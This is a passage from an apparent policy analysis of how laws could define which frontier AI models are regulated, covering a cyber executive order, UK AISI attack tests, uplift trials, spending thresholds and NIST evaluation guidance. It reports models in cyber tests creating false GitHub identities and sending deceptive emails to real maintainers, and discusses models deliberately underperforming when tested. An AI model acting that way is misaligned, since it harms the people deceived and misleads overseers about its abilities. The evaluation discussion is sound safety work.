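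A law could copy this burden of proof and cover a model until its developer shows that the model lacks the ability. But although a company can later remove safeguards it added as a precaution, a company subject to a law needs to know what evidence would release it from the law's requirements. The frameworks leave that to the company's judgement, so a law could borrow their descriptions of the dangers but would have to add the tests and the passing scores.

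### The US executive order of June 2026

The US government has tried to do this for cyberattacks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, a model is a "covered frontier model" if it reaches a certain level on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The order doesn't specify any number of computing operations.

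The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop the benchmark and the threshold. The NSA handles electronic intelligence and the security of military and intelligence networks, and CISA helps to protect civilian ones. The three had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. Even Commerce's consulting role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), in which the lobbying firm BGR compares the order with a draft from May.

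The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War, as appropriate. NIST can advise on how to build the test, but it is not on that list, so it has no guaranteed say in which models count as covered.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The May draft would have allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

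All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licence or permit for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) more cautiously calls it "voluntary in form". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need government approval in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly in July after the administration approved.

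The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a strong critic of Trump, and the export controls came from a separate legal power. But Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). After what happened to Anthropic, a developer may not feel free to refuse. If so, the threshold works more like a legal line than the order's text suggests, and it matters more whether developers know where it is.

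### A framework that nobody has published

The order also told the agencies to design a framework detailing government access. A White House official said that they had completed it by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process and has agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not classify the framework itself, and many people expected to read it. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details.

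Outsiders know about the framework only through unnamed sources with knowledge of the White House meetings. According to these sources, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs in detail who uses it, and the developer's employees have only limited access. The government wants to receive models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

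The condition that a model be closed-source is unrelated to ability. In July, CAISI had found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Under the reported definition, the developer of an American model with the same skills could exempt it by publishing its parameters, even though publication can't be reversed. A voluntary scheme could hardly make Chinese companies submit their models, and the government can test open models without permission once they are released. But the exemption also applies to American developers, whose open models the government could otherwise ask to see before release.

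The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats in Congress were still asking for it in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and it remained unreleased on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

A lawsuit has not produced it either. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, as described in its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

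### Keeping the test secret and the rule public

Keeping a cyber benchmark secret avoids helping criminals, since the benchmark may contain working attacks or unpatched software flaws. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data. A developer that had the tasks and wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail only those tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Developers still need to know the rule. A company planning a release has to decide whether to leave a month for government review, and investors and customers will want to know too. The order's offer to answer questions about a particular model helps companies that are already talking to the government. But Nolan reports that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework, and that companies working with open models don't know whether they could submit them or what would happen if they did.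 Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published.

A columnist for Semafor compares the framework with drug approval and car safety tests, which governments don't keep secret because that wouldn't inspire confidence. He also suspects that officials have little to hide yet, because nobody has worked out how to evaluate these models well. That is plausible. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that models were becoming too good for the usual tests of hacking ability. But if the method is immature, outside criticism would be especially useful.

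The government could protect the test and still tell developers the rule, since only the tasks have to stay secret. Suppose the NSA announced that a model is covered if it takes over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts, and specified how many attempts and which tools each model gets. The network could remain classified. A developer could build a similar one to estimate how often its model would succeed. CAISI already does something like this with PortBench, whose purpose and results are public although its tasks are not.

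Publishing the threshold would tell foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could aim to stay just below it. Without the actual tasks, though, the developer would probably have to make its model weaker at this kind of attack in general, or make it underperform on purpose whenever it seemed to be under test. Weakening the model is roughly what the rule is for, and deliberate underperformance is a problem for any test, whether or not the threshold is public.

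Someone outside the NSA should also be able to check a secret test for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the defence and intelligence agencies in secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would probably improve the test, though it would take longer, but developers would know no more about the threshold than they do now.

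Results can also be kept secret. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 the following month, so any such directive did not stop all publication, at least on Chinese models.

Developers would have a far greater need to know the threshold under a compulsory rule. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and would add biological, chemical and radiological weapons to the list of dangers. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could proceed if the government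 missed its deadline. Under such a law, a company that misjudged a secret threshold could unknowingly release a model illegally. The bill leaves the details to Commerce Department regulations, which could at least make the rule public.

### Attacking a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much an agency can publish about a cyber test without revealing the answers. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with limited access and must complete 32 steps, each dependent on earlier ones, to take over the network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

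In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, although ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

A model must be reliable at every step to complete a long attack, so the rate of complete success can rise suddenly. If every step has the same chance of success, p, and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing all 32 steps is p^32.

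| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 91% | 5% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often recover from a mistake, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows how a small improvement can take a model from one success in 20 attempts, which seems far from dangerous, to succeeding more than half the time. A regulator who records only completed attacks would get little warning of this. The average number of steps completed gives more warning, and UK AISI reports both measures.

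The result also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. UK AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that they were still making progress as they approached the limit. With a tenth as many tokens, the same model would look less capable. A legal threshold based on such a test would have to specify the token limit.

The simulated network had no human defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A complete success is good evidence of a danger to small or careless organisations once an attacker is inside their network, but weaker evidence of a danger to a bank.

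UK AISI also computes time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

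For a regulator, the two kinds of test complement each other. The time horizon uses many separate tasks, so it can track models that are far from able to carry out a complete attack and give some idea of when later models may be able to. The simulated network tests whether a model can combine its skills into a complete attack, which is closer to the actual harm. Neither covers every kind of cyberattack. A model could be poor at taking over networks but very good at writing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords.

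Such tests are themselves dangerous. UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July 2026, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

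UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. Switching off the filters lets a test measure what a thief or a skilled attacker could get from the model, rather than what an ordinary user can get. But testing without filters requires strict containment, and UK AISI responded by building new network controls and live monitoring. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should also require containment, which makes the tests more expensive and limits who can run them.

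### Questions about chemistry

Evaluators can't let a model make a chemical weapon to see whether it succeeds, so they mostly test knowledge. DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has 600 chemistry questions. They have correct answers, so the benchmark can show whether a model was right, which CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 could not. This matters because a confident wrong answer may hinder an attacker.

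A question set is cheap to run and takes only hours, so evaluators can use it on every new model. With 600 questions, chance moves a score near 50% by only about four points in either direction. Evaluators can keep the questions secret and reuse them until they leak. A question set is therefore a good first filter for one danger, just as a general index can be for overall ability.

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also has legitimate uses, so a high score doesn't mean a model is intended for harm. A model built to help drug companies may do very well on chemistry questions. A low score can also mislead if the model could answer the questions but has been trained to refuse. Developers often test a version without this training for that reason, and an outside evaluator would need the same access.

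The larger problem is that answering questions is only part of making anything. Someone also has to get materials, work with their hands, and notice and fix problems. A model can give correct answers that its user can't put into practice. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of difficult questions on practical laboratory work correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The test included no novices, so it doesn't show whether a novice with o3 would be as good as an expert.

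### Trials with people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well the groups do at a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. If the groups are large enough, talent and experience will be split about evenly between them, so a clear difference in results can be attributed to the model.

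In the simplest trials, participants only write a plan. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic considered this close enough to its limit that it couldn't rule out a serious increase in risk, and the result contributed to its decision on stricter safeguards. But even a good plan still has to be carried out, and a model may be less helpful with that than with improving the plan.

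Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that stand in for longer virus research. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which stops a team from picking the best-looking outcome afterwards.

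Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference of one person is not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

The researchers then combined the tasks and estimated that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly hindering people to more than doubling their chances. This analysis was also post hoc, not the main comparison they had planned. The estimate is a reason to run a larger trial but would be a weak basis for a law.

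The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group completed the workflow. If a model doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, roughly four times as many as took part. The results also don't apply to trained scientists, who may know better which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

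Even so, the trial is better evidence about novices than any set of questions. Unlike a question set, it includes the user's misunderstandings and the model's mistakes, and it compares the model with what people could already find online. Someone who had seen only the scores on virology questions would probably have expected a far larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

Nobody could run a trial like this on every model. Researchers have to recruit participants, train them in safety, supervise them for weeks and score their work, and a laboratory has room for only a limited number of people at once. The novices finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. A new trial might give a different answer, but its results would be delayed in the same way.

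Regulators could instead run a trial occasionally and use it to check the cheaper tests. If people with one model do no better than the control group, and people with a stronger model do much better, regulators could use the two models' scores on a question set to estimate where to place a warning level for later models. This would take several large trials, and a government would probably have to pay for them. The 30 days of access under the June order are enough for question sets and simulated attacks, but a laboratory trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues would still be running when the developer released the model.

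## Using money, users and other facts about the developer

Capability tests need a finished model, and the more realistic ones take weeks or months. A law can avoid these problems by covering any company that earns enough, spends enough on research or has enough users, instead of measuring the model.

Facts about a developer, such as its spending, revenue and number of users, don't measure the capability of its models, because a rich company can have a poor model and a company with no customers can have an excellent one. Research spending is a proxy for capability, since strong models have mostly come from companies that spend heavily. The number of users is a proxy for reach, meaning how many people a failure would affect. Revenue is a weaker proxy for reach, and legislators mostly use it to spare companies that couldn't afford to comply.

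### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

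They argue in part that training compute will become harder to define. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated operations count twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing it does for its users might count as training. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's does not.

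They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If the law covers a company only after someone finds a dangerous ability in its model, the company has a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on the developer's own tests, but a smaller one if the government runs the test or the law requires every large developer to run it. A law could use spending to determine who has to test, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs.

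Some risks don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that can carry out long projects but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. Each could look acceptable when tested alone, even though the two would be dangerous together. A law that covers the company can address all of these risks, and it doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on what it has found in any of its models.

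Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies to individual products, which change little once on the market.

Most of these arguments are about what the law should require of a company, not how it should choose which companies to cover. They acknowledge that a law could cover every developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and still impose duties on the whole company. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

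### What the FRONTIER Act covers

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes roughly this approach. It still defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, but it uses money to sort the developers of such models into tiers. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which used revenue but not spending.

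| Rule | Compute used for a model | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test | No test | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Last 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Last 36 months |
| June draft, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million | No test | Previous calendar year |
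| June draft, large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | No test | Previous calendar year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No test | No test | Over $1 billion | Previous year, or planned for this one |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. For a very large developer, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The June draft required this kind of outside assessment for every large developer, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

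The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold of $50 million over 36 months is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the $500 million a year in the June draft. In practice, the Act relies much more on spending. A company with revenue of $20 million a year that spends $400 million a year on AI would be a large developer under the Act, while the draft would not have covered it. A company with revenue of $600 million that spends $200 million would have been large under the draft but would fall into the Act's lowest tier.

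This change makes sense for a law about catastrophic risk, because spending reflects what a company can build better than sales do. But the bill requires both spending and sales, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover it if it had spent more than $1 billion of that in the past year.

State legislators have mostly used revenue. California's 2025 law imposes its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the same amount as in the June draft. A Utah bill, HB 286, also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in annual revenue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

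The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend only on compute and money, although Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would set obligations according to what a system can do. Capability matters later, when a large developer has to assess whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds that the developer sets itself.

The bill is not law, and its text is changing. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions any change to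 the money thresholds. Democrats won the House in November and in January will take over the committee that holds the bill. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will expire and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Counting users

The Utah bill would also have required a large developer to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access. A user count suits this purpose because the harm grows with the number of children who use the chatbot, regardless of how capable it is.

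Counting users is also useful for identifying some larger risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on. An attacker who found a way to manipulate it could disrupt companies across the economy, even if the model had no dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act includes user numbers among its criteria for similar reasons.

The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, since one malicious user may be enough. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, though it may be the company's most capable. The count also depends on the definition of a user. If a developer sells access to 300 businesses and each builds the model into an app with 10,000 customers, the developer has either 300 users or 3 million.

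### Three invented developers

Three made-up companies show how differently these rules work. The first is a carmaker with $30 billion in annual revenue. It spends $4 billion a year on AI, of which $3.4 billion goes to driverless cars and $0.6 billion to a general-purpose model. It used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the general-purpose model, but trained it so badly that it is worse than models people can download for free. The model has 200,000 monthly users.

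The second is a small laboratory that earns $5 million a year and has spent $20 million in total. It downloaded an open model that another company had trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and added 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model is nearly as capable as the best in the world and has 2 million monthly users.

The third is a foreign laboratory with a strong model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and has 10 million monthly users. It earned $150 million over the last three years, including $70 million last year. It reports spending $400 million on AI over those three years, but it actually spent $2 billion, including $1.2 billion last year.

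| Rule | Carmaker with a weak model | Small laboratory with a strong model | Foreign laboratory with low reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Not covered | Large on its true costs, lowest tier on its reported costs |
| June draft | Large developer | Not covered | Frontier developer, but not large |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered on its true costs, not on its reported costs |
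| More than 1 million monthly users | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act puts the carmaker in the highest tier, even though it has the worst model of the three, because the bill counts spending on any kind of AI, including driverless cars. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, which probably leaves the carmaker at $0.6 billion a year. Their definition is better targeted, but it gives a company a reason to describe its general research as something narrower.

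None of the money rules cover the small laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether it is covered depends on the model it downloaded. The bill adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, so if the original developer had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the adapted model would be above the threshold. The laboratory would then probably count as a frontier developer, even if it had added very little itself. A start-up with three employees could fall into the lowest tier the same way, because that tier has no money test. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors says it focuses on only a handful of companies, so this would be an odd result. The June draft would still exclude the laboratory because of its low revenue.

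The FRONTIER Act formally covers the foreign laboratory, since the bill applies to companies in foreign commerce and counts money they spend abroad. However, American officials would have trouble checking the laboratory's accounts, and they couldn't detect underreporting from its compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the final training run would cost about $105 million, so a reported total of $400 million looks plausible. A low total can also be accurate, since the bill counts amounts that a developer has "paid or incurred", which might leave out computing that a government provides for free.

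The user threshold covers both strong models and excludes the weak one, but only because the strong models have more users in this example. It also covers them only after release.

### Split spending, cheap models and late accounts

A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law have long dealt with this problem. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer. So few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to disguise one as several would be fairly obvious.

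The FRONTIER Act adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate needs fixing. It refers only to control "through an intermediary", whereas such definitions usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend. Even a corrected definition wouldn't cover partnerships between independent companies. If two such companies each spent $600 million on a joint model, neither would reach $1 billion.

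Cheap but capable models are a harder problem for rules based on spending. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could identify the leading companies while progress depended on ever larger training runs, because those runs needed scarce chips and energy. If developers can reach the same capability for less, regulators can no longer use spending to identify every developer that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special attention, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

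The FRONTIER Act's money tests apply only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold, so they can reduce a developer's duties but can't bring in a model that the operation count missed. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A law that applied to developers above either the compute threshold or the spending threshold would cover a rich company that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would still miss a small laboratory whose model stands out only when someone tests it or counts its users.

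Audited accounts also usually appear months after the financial year ends, and private American companies generally don't have to publish them. Spending on AI development isn't a standard item in accounts, so someone has to work it out separately. The FRONTIER Act applies its money tests on the first day of every month, which reduces the delay but means relying on unaudited figures.

The 36-month total also takes time to build up. A new laboratory that spends $50 million a month reaches $1 billion after 20 months, and then has at least 90 days to publish its safety plan. It could release a strong model well before the plan is due. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule avoids most of this delay by including planned spending. A company that budgets $1.5 billion for the year would come under the law in January, possibly before it had trained anything, and auditors could later compare the budget with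 what the company spent.

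## Running the test so that others get the same result

Two laboratories that give the same AI model the same questions can easily get different scores, because each chooses its own instructions, tools, time limits and number of attempts. A law that depends on a score therefore has to specify these conditions as well as the benchmark.

NIST has published two documents that help with this. AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, is a guide to running a test. AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, is about calculating the uncertainty of the result.

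### What the draft guide covers

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the draft on 30 January and asked for comments by 31 March. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, still cited the draft, so it had probably not been finalized by then. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, about designing evaluations.

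AI 800-2 covers tests that a program or another AI model can grade. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't serve every purpose. According to Smith's (2026) summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, they work best when the tasks are structured, the answers are verifiable and neither changes over time. They are less suitable for subjective questions, changing situations and work that involves a person.

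The draft therefore fits sets of chemistry questions and most of METR's older tasks. It is a poor fit for GDPval, where professionals compare finished documents, and for trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

The draft has nine practices in three stages. The International Network's guide follows the same steps as far as running the test, and some details below come from that guide.

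| Practice | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the purpose | State how people will use the result and exactly which ability it should measure |
| 1.2 Choose the benchmark | Record what each candidate measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only a proxy for it |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Choose the instructions, harness, internet access, budgets, number of attempts and scoring |
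| 2.2 Write the code | Label each version, so that others can trace a result to the code behind it |
| 2.3 Run the test | Start with a few questions, then run the rest and keep full logs |
| 2.4 Look for faults | Search the logs for bugs, misunderstandings and cheating |
| 3.1 Analyse the results | Calculate the uncertainty as well as the score |
| 3.2 Share the details | Publish the settings and consider publishing results for individual questions and transcripts |
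| 3.3 Make qualified claims | Limit each claim to what the test covered |

### Choosing what to measure and with which questions

Suppose a regulator wants to know which new models are good enough at finding software flaws to need a closer look. Under the first practice, the evaluator writes down this purpose before choosing a test. The evaluator also defines the ability to be measured, because finding a familiar kind of flaw in a short program is different from finding an unknown one in a large program.

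The evaluator must also decide whether typical or extreme performance matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". For software flaws, the regulator should look at the model's best performance, because an attacker would try to get it.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, tried out the draft on several language models that recommended homes to buyers, to see whether they steered people by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the most important decisions come at this early stage, since even a well-run test can miss a harm that nobody thought to include in its purpose. NFHA wants NIST to add explicit tests for discrimination, but its point applies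 equally to cyberattacks.

When choosing a benchmark, evaluators should check that its questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the models they want to compare. The International Network also advises them to read some of the questions, find out whether models may have seen them in training, and calculate how many questions they need. Repeating the test can't show whether the questions measure the intended ability.

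Automatic grading also affects the choice, because it favours tasks with answers a machine can check, and these may not be the tasks the regulator cares about. An evaluator can use another AI model to grade freer answers, but should compare a sample of its grades with those of human graders. NFHA encountered another risk, which is that the grading model's developer may retire it and so break the test. A replacement might grade more strictly or more leniently, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. For a test that has to last for years, a regulator should prefer to use a simple program as the grader, or an open-weight model that it can keep on its own servers.

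### One model on two harnesses

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can change the result a great deal. Suppose a test consists of puzzles that resemble small video games, and the model has to discover the rules by experimenting. A model might solve 60% of the puzzles with a standard harness and 95% with one supplied by its developer.

The standard harness works the same way for every model, while the developer's harness helps this model manage its context, the text it can process at one time. A long game can fill the context, and the model or the software around it must then select which earlier moves to keep, summarise or drop. A model that loses its notes on the rules may have to work them out again.

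Both scores are correct. The 60% is fairer for comparing the model with others, and the 95% is better evidence of what the model can do with good support. If a law covered every model scoring above 80%, a developer that wanted to avoid the law would cite the lower score.

A standard for comparing models should fix one harness, publish it and give it a version number. That harness may still favour some models, because developers train their models with particular tools and a model may perform worse with unfamiliar ones. For judging danger, the standard should also require a test with the best harness available, including the developer's own, and a report of both scores, because attackers can choose their own harness.

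### Getting the model's best performance

An evaluator may also have to adjust the instructions, the tools or the amount of reasoning several times before a model performs well. This is called elicitation, or performance optimisation in NIST's draft. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. For example, a model might fail a question about software flaws only because it answered in the wrong format.

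Too much elicitation on the same questions inflates the score, because the evaluator ends up with settings that happen to suit those questions. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good sets of instructions, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be nearly 5 points too high.

To avoid this, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three groups. The evaluator looks closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, uses 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the settings, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final group while adjusting the settings. The percentages are only a starting point, since the right split depends mostly on how many questions the evaluator needs for adjustment.

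This rule makes the score from a small test less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final score, a score of 70% in one attempt has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction. With all 200 questions, the margin would be about six. A regulator would do better to pay for a separate practice set, as METR has done, and keep the whole benchmark for the final run.

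A standard can't specify the best instructions in advance, because instructions that help one model may make another perform worse. The International Network suggests always using the same scoring but allowing different instructions when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A standard could still set the amount of effort, such as five working days for each model, and require a record of every setting tried, including those the evaluator discarded. Otherwise a developer could put little effort into getting good results from its model and report the low score as the model's best.

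Evaluators also have to report whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could otherwise pass.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can process during a task. A small budget can lower the score, as it did in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which determines how long they work on a problem before answering.

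The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that NIST's draft covers limits on tokens, time and money, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. None of these limits allows every model the same amount of work. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens may hold more text for one model than for another. How much a model can do in a fixed time depends on how fast the provider's computers are, and a fixed budget buys more each time prices fall.

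A standard could fix a token limit for the official score and also require the scores at a tenth and a hundredth of that limit. This often requires no extra runs, because the logs record which attempts succeeded within those lower limits. Suppose a model scores 20% with one million tokens, 35% with ten million and 50% with 100 million. It is still improving by 15 points with each tenfold increase, so 50% is probably not the most it can do. If it had scored 49% with ten million and 50% with 100 million, a higher limit would probably make little difference.

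### Repeated attempts

A model may give different answers to the same question. Evaluators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Some variation remains even at zero temperature, for example because of how the provider's computers group requests. Evaluators therefore often run each question several times, and then have to decide how to count the results.

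The table compares two invented models, each of which succeeds in 30% of its attempts overall. One has a 30% chance of solving any question on each attempt. The other always solves the same 30% of the questions and never solves the rest. Each model gets five attempts at every question.

| How to count five attempts at a question | Same chance on every question | Always the same result on a question |
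|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 30% | 30% |
| At least one success, known as pass@5 | 83% | 30% |
| At least three successes | 16% | 30% |
| Five successes | 0.2% | 30% |

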